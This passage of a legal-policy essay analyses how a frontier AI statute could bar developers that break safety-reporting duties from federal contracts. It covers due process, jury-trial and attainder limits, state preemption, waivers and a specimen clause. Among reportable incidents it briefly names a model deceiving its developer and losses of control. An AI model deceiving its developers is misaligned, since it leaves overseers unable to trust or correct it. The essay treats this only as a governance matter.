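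In 1980 the same court considered a constitutional question in a case involving Old Dominion Dairy Products, which supplied milk to American military bases abroad and had almost no other business. In March 1979 an Air Force analyst reported that irregularities in the company's Okinawa contract showed a lack of integrity. A contracting officer then rejected the company's low bid for the next Okinawa contract and paid a competitor about $1.4 million more. A second officer relied on the same report to reject its low bid in Yokohama. Officials spoke to the company repeatedly in the five days before bids closed, but nobody mentioned the accusation.

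In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), Judge Harry Edwards held that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law. The government harms a company's "liberty" interest in doing business when it accuses the company of dishonesty and shuts it out of government work as a result. Officials therefore have to tell the company about the charges and give it some opportunity to answer before they effectively bar it, but they don't have to hold a formal hearing. The court pointed out that the officials in Okinawa had wired the report to Yokohama the day they made their decision, and could just as easily have wired it to the company.

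A company that wins such a case does not necessarily get the contract. The court refused to give Old Dominion either contract and told the lower court to determine whether later proceedings had given the company a chance to clear its name. In *ATL Inc v. United States* (1984), another federal appeals court kept an injunction on four Navy contracts until the Navy gave a suspended contractor a proper proceeding, but it did not award the company the contracts. GAO, which hears protests from losing bidders, reads *Old Dominion* as covering rejections for lack of integrity across more than one purchase, so a company that loses a single bid this way may have a weaker claim.

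A criminal conviction meets most of the requirements in these two decisions, because the defendant has already received specific charges and had the right to cross-examine witnesses. The statute gives notice of the exclusion. The Gonzalez debarments lacked that notice, which is partly why Thomas Gonzalez won even though he had pleaded guilty.

But a conviction settles only what the criminal court decided. Burger called the guilty plea "cogent evidence" in favor of debarring Thomas Gonzalez. Nothing in the record showed that his sister Carmen, whom the agency had also debarred, knew about the certificates or took part, and there were no findings about the company's role. An AI law that automatically excluded a convicted developer's affiliates would likewise exclude parties who had not had a trial, so they would need a chance to dispute their connection to the crime or to the developer.

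When exclusion follows an agency finding, no court has heard the evidence, so the agency itself must provide a fair procedure. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much procedure is required depends on the harm to the company, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. According to Edwards, *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) allowed a suspension of up to one month with no opportunity to respond. A bar lasting several years requires more procedure. A statute could make exclusion automatic after an agency finding, but only if the developer could contest the finding before being excluded.

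An outside audit would be a poor substitute for such a finding. The report against Old Dominion also came from an audit, and the irregularities it listed turned out to depend on seriously disputed readings of complicated contract terms. An auditor's opinion that a developer had not "substantially complied" with its own safety framework could easily involve similar disputes. If that opinion alone triggered exclusion, the developer would have a strong due process claim.

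### Whether a court has to find the violation

Even a fair agency hearing may not be enough for some penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in its own proceedings that George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm had defrauded investors, and it fined them $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury trial. The Court reasoned that the claim closely resembled fraud under the common law, which English and early American judges developed, and that only courts of law could traditionally enforce fines.

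The Court left an exception for "public rights." These are matters, such as immigration and the granting of public benefits, that the executive and legislative branches could historically decide without a court. The commission had also barred Jarkesy from the securities industry, but the Court's reasoning concerned the fine, so it left open whether an agency can impose a bar by itself.

The next major case concerns Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that hired 96 foreign workers in 2015 through the H-2A visa program for seasonal farm labor. The Labor Department found that the farm had broken its promises on housing, meals, transportation and hours of work. It ordered the farm to pay $212,250 in penalties and $369,703 in back wages, which one of the department's own judges later reduced slightly.

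In *Sun Valley Orchards v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2025), Judge Thomas Hardiman held for a federal appeals court in Philadelphia that the department's case against the farm belonged in a federal court. Article III of the Constitution gives judicial power to judges with life tenure, and the department had in effect brought a breach of contract claim before a judge who lacked that tenure. The department argued that the case was about immigration, but the court answered that rules on kitchens and working hours are employment law. The court did not decide whether the farm could also demand a jury, because the farm had not made that claim in its complaint.

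These cases involved money. Whether the same rule applies to exclusion from federal contracts is unsettled, and both sides have respectable arguments.

A developer could argue that exclusion is at least as punitive as a fine. Under *Jarkesy*, a remedy meant to punish or deter seems to belong in court, and Hardiman treated even back wages this way because the department had imposed them partly to deter other employers. The developer could also cite the Congressional Research Service's view that statutory exclusions are punishments. Some likely triggers for exclusion also resemble old common-law claims. A false safety certification resembles fraud, and breaking a promise made in a federal contract resembles breach of contract.

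The developer could also point to *FCC v. AT&T*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T $57 million and Verizon nearly $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure 8–1, but only because the orders did not require the companies to pay. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026) explains that a company can decline to pay, and the government then has to sue and prove its case from the beginning. The FCC can't penalize a company merely for ignoring the order, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026). A developer couldn't ignore an exclusion, because contracting officers would stop awarding it contracts as soon as it was listed.

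The government would first answer that exclusion takes no money from the company. It is a buyer's decision not to buy, which has no obvious counterpart among the remedies of the old common-law courts. The farm's own lawyers give this argument some support. In their *Respondent's Brief on the Merits*, McClain, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that granting or revoking a government privilege is typically a matter of public right. They compare the farm's case to patents, which officials can revoke, although courts decide who owes money over them. Hardiman likewise wrote that the Labor Department could use its own proceedings to bar the farm from the visa program. This only modestly supports contract exclusions, however, because he tied it to the government's control of the border.

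The government could also argue that the kind of duty a developer broke makes a jury unnecessary. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency impose penalties for violations of workplace safety rules without a jury. Two weeks before the *Sun Valley* decision, the same appeals court had likened a case about technical rules on hazardous materials to *Atlas Roofing*. A duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is much more like those rules than like fraud. But the Supreme Court may overrule *Atlas Roofing*, as the farm's lawyers have asked it to do.

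The government probably has the better argument if the agency only excludes the developer and the violated duty is technical. Its position is weaker if, in one proceeding, the agency finds that a developer lied, fines it and excludes it. A statute can avoid the problem by making exclusion depend on a court's judgment. The FRONTIER Act already requires the government to sue for its fines, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) a defendant in such a suit can have a jury decide whether it broke the law.

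The Supreme Court heard the *Sun Valley* case on November 10, 2026, and the justices seemed divided, according to KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, warned that sending all civil penalties to the courts would be the "nuclear option" and disrupt programs as different as Medicare and student loans. Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*, expected a decision in mid-2027.

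The government's main argument in that case is that hiring workers through the visa program is a privilege, so the agency that grants the privilege can also decide related disputes over money. If the Court agrees, an agency could presumably decide whether a company has forfeited the privilege of selling to the government. The Cato Institute's *Farm Owners Accused of Labor Violations*, which describes the institute's brief for the farm, replies that this theory would make employers give up their right to a court as a condition of joining the program. A ruling for the farm might not affect exclusions, since the farm objects only to the monetary orders. But a broad ruling would encourage employers debarred under the wage laws to argue that a court should also have decided whether they violated those laws.

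### When exclusion counts as criminal punishment

Two further protections apply only to criminal punishment. The government can't punish someone twice for the same offense (double jeopardy), and it can't punish conduct under a law passed afterwards. If exclusion counted as criminal punishment, the government couldn't exclude a developer and then prosecute it for the same violation.

*Hudson v. United States* (1997) makes that argument very hard to win. A federal banking regulator had fined three Oklahoma bank officers over improper loans and barred them from working in banking without its permission. Prosecutors then charged them with crimes over much the same conduct. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the fines and the bar were civil. Courts first ask whether Congress meant a penalty to be civil, and if it did, they treat the penalty as criminal only on the "clearest proof".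 The Court noted that debarment has not historically been considered punishment, and that a civil penalty may deter people without becoming criminal.

*Bae v. Shalala* (1995) applied similar reasoning to a retroactive exclusion. Kun Chae Bae, the president of a generic drug company, pleaded guilty to a crime over a payment to a Food and Drug Administration official. Congress later passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, and the agency used the act to bar him permanently from working for drug companies with products before it. A federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the bar, holding that the act was meant to protect the integrity of drug approvals and that neither the bar's permanence nor its deterrent effect made it punishment.

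Congress could therefore probably exclude a developer because of a conviction that predates the statute. It would have to say so clearly, because under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) courts presume that new statutes do not attach new consequences to past conduct. A developer can't have violated a duty to publish a safety framework before any law imposed one, so retroactivity would matter mainly if Congress used existing offenses, such as fraud, as triggers.

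*Hudson* and *Jarkesy* define punishment differently, and a drafter has to satisfy both. Congress can state that an exclusion is meant to deter violations and it will still be civil under *Hudson*, but the same statement helps a developer argue under *Jarkesy* that only a court can impose the exclusion. Stating that the exclusion protects the government from unreliable suppliers is less risky, provided that the rest of the law fits that purpose. A fixed five-year bar that gives no credit for correcting the problem would fit it poorly.

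### Why a law should not name the developer

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down an act that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom some members of Congress had accused of subversive activities.

A law that names a company can survive a constitutional challenge if it has a purpose other than punishment. In 2017 Congress barred every federal agency from using products or services of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. Kaspersky sued, and in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and Congress had reason to fear that the Russian government would exploit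 that access. The court considered the ban a reasonable way to protect federal systems. Losing the government as a customer was also a much lighter burden than the bans on whole occupations that courts had previously struck down.

*Kaspersky* offers little support for a law that excludes a developer for breaking safety rules. Congress could perhaps exclude a developer by name because its models posed a danger inside government systems. But if Congress did so because the developer had skipped an audit, it would be deciding guilt and imposing the consequence itself, which is very close to what the Bill of Attainder Clause forbids.

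A general rule is much safer, even if it covers few companies. Only a handful could meet the FRONTIER Act's test for a very large developer, but any company can grow into that group, and every member can avoid exclusion by obeying the law. A court or agency, not Congress, would decide who had violated it.

General wording does not keep a law from singling out a company if it describes a past event that fits only that company. In 1990 Congress closed Prince William Sound, in Alaska, to any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons of oil after March 22, 1989. The *Exxon Valdez* had run aground there two days after that date. The ship's owner challenged the law as a bill of attainder, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *SeaRiver Maritime v. Mineta* (2002) because keeping the ship out of the sound was not punishment. Congress would find it harder to defend a law that barred "any developer"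 responsible for a particular incident in a particular month from all federal contracts, because that bar would cover far more than the place or product involved.

### State exclusions for breaking federal law

*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) is the main obstacle for a state that wants to stop buying from developers that break a federal AI law. A Wisconsin law barred the state from doing business for three years with any company that had violated the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective bargaining, three times within five years. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Wisconsin law, even though the state relied on orders that federal courts had already enforced and made no findings of its own.

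Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, as any private buyer may. The Court disagreed because the law's obvious purpose was to deter labor violations, wherever they occurred and whether or not they affected the state's purchases. Congress had already chosen the remedies for those violations, and Wisconsin could not add another, even by using its spending power instead of a fine.

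The result was different in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993). A Massachusetts agency was cleaning up the harbor and required its contractors to accept a labor agreement that included a promise not to strike. Nonunion builders argued that federal labor law overrode the requirement. The Court unanimously upheld it because the agency was acting as the owner of a particular project, wanted the work finished without disruption, and had made a demand that a private owner could also make.

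The two cases draw a fairly clear line for AI laws. If a state barred a developer from all state contracts for three years after a federal court fined it for reporting an incident late, the bar would closely resemble the Wisconsin law, especially if the late report concerned a model that the state never used. If a state buying a system to process benefit claims required bidders to provide a recent independent audit of the model, the condition would be much closer to *Boston Harbor* because it concerns the quality of the product.

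*Gould* may not fully apply to an AI law, because federal labor law displaces state rules unusually broadly and another federal statute might leave states more room. Congress can also expressly permit state exclusions. The FRONTIER Act's protection for state laws on "procurement or use" of AI systems would help a state, but a developer could argue that the clause covers rules about the systems a state buys, not penalties for violating federal duties.

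A state's purchasing rule can also conflict with federal policy outside labor law. Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the restriction because Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the President flexibility over them. A state could face the same objection if it excluded developers for longer than a federal AI law did, or for more kinds of violation.

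### Exclusion by executive order

Federal statutes can also limit the President's power over federal purchasing. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), because federal labor law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements and the order penalized them for it.

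A President who excluded developers for violating a federal AI law would have a better case, since the order would penalize conduct that Congress had prohibited. But a developer could still argue that Congress had chosen fines instead of exclusion as the remedy. Congress would remove that argument by writing exclusion into the statute, because *Gould* and *Reich* protect its choices from states and the President and do not restrict Congress itself.

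## How a frontier AI statute could carry automatic exclusion

Congress could bar a frontier developer from new federal contracts as soon as a court found that it had knowingly broken a clear duty, such as reporting a serious incident. The most defensible exclusion would cover only AI contracts and end once the developer corrected the problem. It would also exempt a developer that reported an incident late but on its own initiative, because otherwise the developer might not report it.

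### Proposals so far

Several groups have proposed using federal contracts to influence frontier developers, mostly by setting conditions for winning a contract rather than by penalizing companies that break a law. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, recommended making government contracts with AI and cloud computing companies conditional on safety practices, including risk assessments before training and release, independent internal audits and strong cybersecurity.

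The closest American proposal dates from May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of easier and faster cyberattacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked President Trump to limit federal contracts to developers that complete a government evaluation of their models before release and receive "a greenlight for release." Companies that failed the review would lose access to "lucrative government contracts," according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026).

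This differs from exclusion for a violation, because a developer that fails an evaluation has broken no law and can sell to the government as soon as it passes. The evaluation also tests the model, not the developer's conduct, so a developer could pass every time and still conceal a theft of its model weights. The letter calls pre-release checks "necessary but insufficient" and also recommends incident reporting.

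Executive Order 14409, which followed, relied on voluntary review. Its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The order would not necessarily rule out a contract condition, because a contract condition is not a license. Americans for Responsible Innovation's later and more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), relies on statutory penalties and does not mention government contracts.

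British discussions of how to make AI companies comply have included barring violators from all public contracts. There appears to be no published American proposal to do the same for violations of a frontier AI law.

Other American proposals use different consequences. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative Ted Lieu (D-California), would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. It would fine violators up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, but would not bar them from federal contracts. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes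 blocking the public release of any model that fails a review. Blocking a release is much harsher than exclusion from federal contracts, because it stops sales to everyone.

### The trigger

A criminal conviction is the legally safest trigger for exclusion, but it would seldom apply under a bill like the FRONTIER Act, whose penalties are mostly civil. Congress could make more violations criminal, but executives would then risk prosecution over late reports. Prosecutors would also have the same reasons to protect an important supplier as they had in the Pfizer case.

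A civil judgment would suit the FRONTIER Act better as the trigger for exclusion, since the government already has to sue to collect the Act's fines. The main weakness is that most developers would probably settle before a judgment. If a settlement also triggered exclusion, they would have less reason to settle.

The FRONTIER Act also lets state attorneys general sue for the same fines. The U.S. House text lets the U.S. Attorney General intervene in these suits or put them on hold by suing over the same violations. But if every judgment counted toward exclusion, a state could still cause a federal exclusion that no federal official had sought. Congress could count only judgments that the U.S. Attorney General obtained, though this would give one official control over the trigger.

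An agency finding would usually be faster. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could fine a company after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and Congress could attach exclusion to the same finding. However, having one agency find the violation, impose the fine and exclude the company is the combination most exposed to a challenge under *SEC v. Jarkesy*.

A false certification could also trigger exclusion. With each bid, a developer would certify that it had published its framework, completed its latest audit and filed every incident report then due. The statute could also require it to repeat the certification every 90 days, as S. 5601 would require of Pentagon suppliers. A developer that had missed a deadline could certify truthfully once it filed the report, so it would have a reason to file late rather than not at all. But the certification requirement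 wouldn't apply to developers that never bid, and an agency may have no way of knowing about an incident that a developer has hidden.

Whichever trigger Congress chose would need to separate clear breaches from disputes about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The August plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar distinction. It treats a developer's compliance with its published framework as a technical question that the government could eventually delegate to private verifiers, but the adequacy of the framework as a policy judgment that the government would always make.

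The line for exclusion should be stricter than that. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing, people can disagree even about whether the developer followed it. The FRONTIER Act's duties divide roughly as follows.

| Clear enough to trigger exclusion | Too contested |
|---|---|
| The developer published no framework | Its framework was too weak |
| It obtained no annual audit | It did not "substantially comply" with its framework |
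| It hired no licensed verifier | Its model's benefits do not outweigh the catastrophic risk |
| It did not report a known theft of model weights | It underestimated how dangerous a model's behavior was |

Even the 72-hour reporting deadline can be unclear, because the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A theft of weights is fairly easy to recognize, but a model deceiving its developer is harder, because the deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and engineers could disagree about that for weeks. If exclusion required a knowing violation, a developer that honestly thought it had nothing to report would not be excluded, although it might still owe a fine.

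Disputes about safety also need a faster remedy than exclusion. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that if a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until they resolve the dispute. A developer barred only from federal contracts could keep selling a dangerous model to everyone else.

### Whether a model is like a polluting plant

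The Clean Water Act bars federal contracts only for work at the plant where the crime occurred. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent would be to bar only the model involved in the violation. Agencies could still buy the developer's other models, so the government would keep its supplier.

But a model is much easier to replace than a plant. The developer could adjust a barred model slightly and sell it under a new name. The FRONTIER Act has already dealt with this problem in its emergency orders, which normally cover two further groups of models:

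- versions of the model with modified weights, for example after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model;
- models developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the original model's outputs, weights or internal representations.

Congress could use the same wording for contracts, but if a developer uses each model to help train the next one, the bar could gradually cover everything the developer makes. It would then be a bar on the whole developer, with the added expense of disputes over what "substantial part" means. A bar that named one model also might not cover another built from the same base model, because neither is necessarily a modification of the other.

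A second problem is that the cause of the violation is often outside the model. A company's two chemical plants usually have separate equipment and local managers, but a developer's models may share engineers, data centers and security systems. Suppose a thief steals the weights of one model through a weak login system that protects all of them. An agency that switched to another of the developer's models would still rely on the same system.

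Some violations do not involve a particular model. A developer's framework has to cover all its frontier models, so if the developer failed to publish a framework, there would be no obvious equivalent of a "violating facility." Barring a model that the developer had already withdrawn would have no effect.

The analogy therefore works only for a violation confined to one model, such as a false statement in that model's public report. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses, but it addresses whom a law should cover, not what a violator should lose. According to the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, one reason to regulate developers is that a system's abilities come partly from the software and computing power around the model, so a rule written for models alone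 may soon be out of date. The argument for focusing on developers is at least as strong for exclusion, because most of the clear breaches are failures by a company's management.

### The developer or its AI business

Barring the whole developer would be the simplest rule to administer, because contracting officers would only have to look up one company in SAM. But some developers also sell ordinary software, cloud storage and other services that agencies use every day. Excluding a company like Microsoft or Google from all federal work over a late incident report would be excessive. Agencies would probably grant so many waivers that the rule would have little effect.

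A better option is to bar the developer from new contracts for AI systems and services, whichever of its models they use. This would match the bar to the offense, as the generic drug law does. It would cover the staff and systems that the models share, and the government could keep buying the developer's unrelated products.

People would still argue about the boundary, because developers increasingly build AI into ordinary software. A statute could allow an agency to buy such a product with the AI features switched off, if it is available and usable in that form.

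A barred model could also reach the government through another contractor, such as a consulting firm that uses it to write reports for a federal agency. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which negotiates many federal purchasing agreements, would require contractors to disclose all AI systems they use to perform a contract. But according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the instructions limit the clause to contracts for AI capabilities, even though its text could be read more broadly. The limit on subcontracts in subpart 9.4 might not prevent such indirect use either, because it exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and many AI subscriptions may qualify.

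Congress would also need to define the developer's affiliates better than the FRONTIER Act does. The AI Kill Switch Act has a better definition, which covers any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. An affiliate should still have a chance to show that it had no part in the violation.

### Length and correction

A fixed term of exclusion, such as the three years in the wage laws, is predictable. But three years is a long time in AI, and a developer that fixed its reporting system in a month would still be excluded for the full term. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which address much greater dangers, last only 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce renews them.

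A bar that lasts until the developer corrects the violation could end before it began, because a developer corrects a late report by filing it. The statute would have to require the developer to correct the cause as well. For instance, if the report was late because nobody in the company had authority to send it, the developer would have to give someone that authority. The risk is that the bar could then last for years, as exclusions under the EPA's similar test for polluters can.

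Congress could limit this risk by borrowing a requirement from the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders must state in advance how the developer can get them lifted. It could require the regulator to publish the conditions for lifting the bar soon after the judgment, decide requests to lift it within a fixed time, and lift it after a year unless the violation was continuing.

It would make sense for a developer's independent verifier to report what the developer has changed and for the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to certify the correction. Verifiers seem well placed to check the changes, because under the FRONTIER Act they would already be examining very large developers at least every six months. But the developer hires its verifier, so a verifier that certified corrections would be deciding whether its own client could sell to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation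 would reduce such conflicts by paying verifiers through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of their revenue can come from one developer, yet it would still leave every binding consequence to the government.

### Waivers

Only a few companies can build frontier models, so agencies would often ask for waivers. The head of the agency that needs the model knows best what the agency would lose without it, but also has the most reason to grant a waiver. Requiring the President's approval would make waivers rarer and slower. The statute could also let the Under Secretary decide at the agency's request, as HHS-OIG does in health care, but a Commerce Department official would be judging military needs.

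The test for granting a waiver and the reporting rules probably matter more than who grants it. The "justifiable" standard in H.R. 6916 would rule out almost no waivers. A better test is whether the agency has an urgent need that no other supplier can meet in time. Each waiver could cover one contract for at most a year, with the reasons sent to Congress within days. The FRONTIER Act allows three days to send Congress an emergency order, so a short deadline is realistic.

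An agency may also treat developers unequally. It could refuse a waiver to a developer it is in a dispute with and grant one to a competitor in the same position. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, for example, was still unresolved in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that officials stay out of safety reviews of a company while their agency is in litigation or a contract dispute with it. The same rule would be useful for decisions on ending an exclusion, but harder to apply to waivers, because only the agency can say what it needs. Publishing the reasons for waiver decisions would make unequal treatment easier to see.

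### One late report under five rules

Suppose a very large developer learns on March 1 that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its models. Its report is due on March 4, but it files on April 3, 30 days late. Nobody outside the company knows about the theft before the report. At $1 million a day, the developer could owe up to $30 million.

In September the developer hopes to renew a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The Vanguard USA reports that in 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to the same amount with each of four frontier AI companies. The table treats the renewal as a new contract and shows what would happen if the FRONTIER Act included an exclusion modeled on each existing law.

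| Model | Who decides | What the developer loses | When it ends | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | Nobody, after a conviction | Nothing, because late reporting is not a crime | Does not begin | None |
| Davis-Bacon Act | The regulator, if it proves disregard | All new federal contracts, but probably not by September | After three years | Strong before the deadline, mixed after it |
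| Service Contract Act | The regulator, unless the developer proves unusual circumstances | All new federal contracts, but probably not by September | After three years | Discourages late reports |
| Drug-Free Workplace Act | The Defense Department | Possibly payments on the current contract, then the renewal | After up to five years | Weak |
| Discretionary debarment | A debarring official | Possibly the renewal, as soon as the official proposes debarment | Generally within three years, or with an agreement | Encourages late reports |

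Under the Clean Water Act approach, the result would change only if Congress made late reporting a crime. A conviction would automatically bar the model whose weights the intruder copied. If the Defense Department was buying a newer model, the developer would still lose nothing. The report would also amount to a confession, so the developer's lawyers might advise against filing it.

Under the Davis-Bacon model, exclusion would depend on why the report was late. If the developer's lawyers honestly disagreed about whether the theft had happened, the regulator would have trouble proving disregard. If executives held the report back until after a product launch, disregard would be easy to prove. Filing on April 3 would help the developer show that it took the duty seriously, but the regulator could still impose the full three-year exclusion.

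Under the Service Contract Act model, the developer would have to show that it was not even neglectful, and a company that missed a 72-hour deadline by a month could hardly do so. In practice, the Labor Department spares most employers that cooperate early. But a developer deciding whether to report could not rely on similar leniency, especially if the regulator was new.

Under the Drug-Free Workplace Act model, the developer would promise in its contract to report incidents. The Defense Department could withhold payments soon after it learned of the late report, well before any debarment. But the department also needs the developer's models, so it would have a reason to accept the apology and renew the contract. If Congress copied the act's exemption for commercial purchases, the rule might not apply to the contract at all.

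Discretionary debarment would give the developer the most credit for reporting the theft. It could also exclude the developer fastest. If an official proposed debarment in August, the developer would be ineligible in September, before anyone had decided the case. More likely, the developer would sign an administrative agreement to improve its incident reporting, and the Defense Department could then renew the contract.

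### Reporting late or never

A developer that has missed the deadline can still report the incident or stay silent. Suppose that if it stays silent, the government discovers the incident either after a year or never. The maximum fine after a year is $365 million. Suppose also that exclusion would cost the developer the full $200 million contract, which overstates the loss because $200 million is a ceiling on revenue, not profit.

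Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds the cost of reporting now divided by the cost of discovery later. If exclusion follows every late report, for example, reporting costs $230 million ($30 million plus $200 million) and discovery costs $565 million ($365 million plus $200 million), so reporting is cheaper when the chance of discovery is above about 41 percent.

| Rule | Cost of reporting 30 days late | Cost if discovered after a year | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
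|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | $30 million | $365 million | 8 percent |
| Fines, and exclusion for any late report | $230 million | $565 million | 41 percent |
| Fines, and exclusion only if the developer did not come forward | $30 million | $565 million | 5 percent |

The percentages depend on invented facts and maximum fines, but how the three rules rank does not. As long as the fine for staying silent is larger than the fine for reporting late, excluding every late reporter makes silence more attractive than it would be under fines alone, while excluding only those who did not come forward makes it less attractive.

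One advantage of the stricter rule is that it gives a developer more reason to report on time, since being late would cost it $230 million instead of $30 million. Congress would have to decide whether it cared more about getting reports on time or about hearing of every incident. For thefts of model weights and losses of control, learning of an incident a month late is surely better than never learning of it.

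Recent proposals already favor companies that come forward. The AI Kill Switch Act would make voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines and excuse minor or technical violations corrected within 30 days of discovery. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a truthful disclosure alone would never lead to a penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes legal protections for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These protections would not apply in certain serious cases or cases of bad faith.

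### Specimen wording

The following clause could go into a law like the FRONTIER Act. It combines a civil judgment with a bar on AI contracts and an exception for voluntary late reports.

> (a) Bar. No executive agency may award, renew or extend a contract with a frontier developer for an artificial intelligence system or service after a court enters final judgment, in an action by the Attorney General, that the developer knowingly:
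>
> (1) failed to publish a frontier AI framework, obtain an audit or report a critical safety incident when this Act required it;
>
> (2) made a false statement in a report under this Act; or
>
> (3) violated an emergency order.
>
> (b) Affiliates and successors. The bar applies to an affiliate that the court finds took part in the violation, and to any successor that acquires the developer's frontier models.
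>
> (c) Late reports. Subsection (a)(1) does not apply to a late incident report if the developer proves that it submitted a complete and truthful report before it knew of any government inquiry into the incident.
>
> (d) End. Within 30 days after the judgment, the Under Secretary shall publish the conditions for ending the bar. The bar ends one year after the judgment, or earlier if the Under Secretary certifies that the developer has corrected the violation and its causes. If the violation continues beyond one year, the bar continues until the violation ends. The Under Secretary shall decide a request for certification within 30 days.
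>
> (e) Waiver. The head of an agency may waive the bar for one contract, for up to one year, on a written finding that the agency has an urgent need that no other supplier can meet. The agency head may not delegate this power and shall send the finding to Congress within seven days.
>
> (f) Other law. This section applies notwithstanding section 8(l).

The developer in the example could owe the fine but would keep its eligibility under subsection (c), because it reported the theft before anyone asked. If it had stayed silent, a judgment would have barred it from new AI contracts across the government. A developer could try to abuse the exception by waiting to report until it expected to be caught, but the daily fines would continue and could reach about $180 million after six months.

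The government would have to prove that the violation was knowing, as it must prove disregard under the Davis-Bacon Act. The developer would have to prove only that it came forward in time. Subsection (f) refers to the FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause because a developer that defied an emergency order might otherwise argue that the clause protected it from exclusion. A full version would also set deadlines for listing the developer in SAM.

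The clause's main weakness is that it would rarely exclude anyone. A large developer would usually settle before judgment, and the Attorney General would probably accept reforms as part of the settlement. The clause might still be useful, since the prospect of exclusion would give the government more bargaining power.

### The case for having no exclusion

If exclusion would rarely happen, Congress could reasonably leave it out. Fines apply to every frontier developer, whereas exclusion affects only those that want federal contracts. A developer that sells mainly to consumers would be little affected by it. The fines are also large enough to matter without exclusion, since those for a violation lasting 200 days could equal the full value of the contract in the example.

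Exclusion would also hurt the government. An agency that had built its cyber defenses around one developer's models might have to replace them when the contract expired. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that if American models seem vulnerable to sudden disruptions, governments and companies may turn to Chinese or other foreign models. The letter concerns an opaque process for restricting models, so its warning applies less to a public rule that takes effect only after a court judgment. But agencies would face similar practical problems in replacing a model.

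Supporters of exclusion could reply that the government already uses blunter tools. Third Way reports that an export control directive of June 12, 2026, targeted Anthropic's Fable 5 model and effectively suspended it. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that the government gave customers no notice and followed no formal process. A statutory exclusion would be far more predictable, but the government would keep its existing powers, so developers would face both.

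For the worst cases, agencies can already suspend or debar a developer at their discretion, and an official can consider a voluntary report without a special exception. Congress would only have to ensure that the FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause did not block such decisions. An agency worried about a particular model could also require a recent evaluation before buying it. This would protect the agency even if the developer had broken no law, and the developer could qualify again as soon as its model passed.
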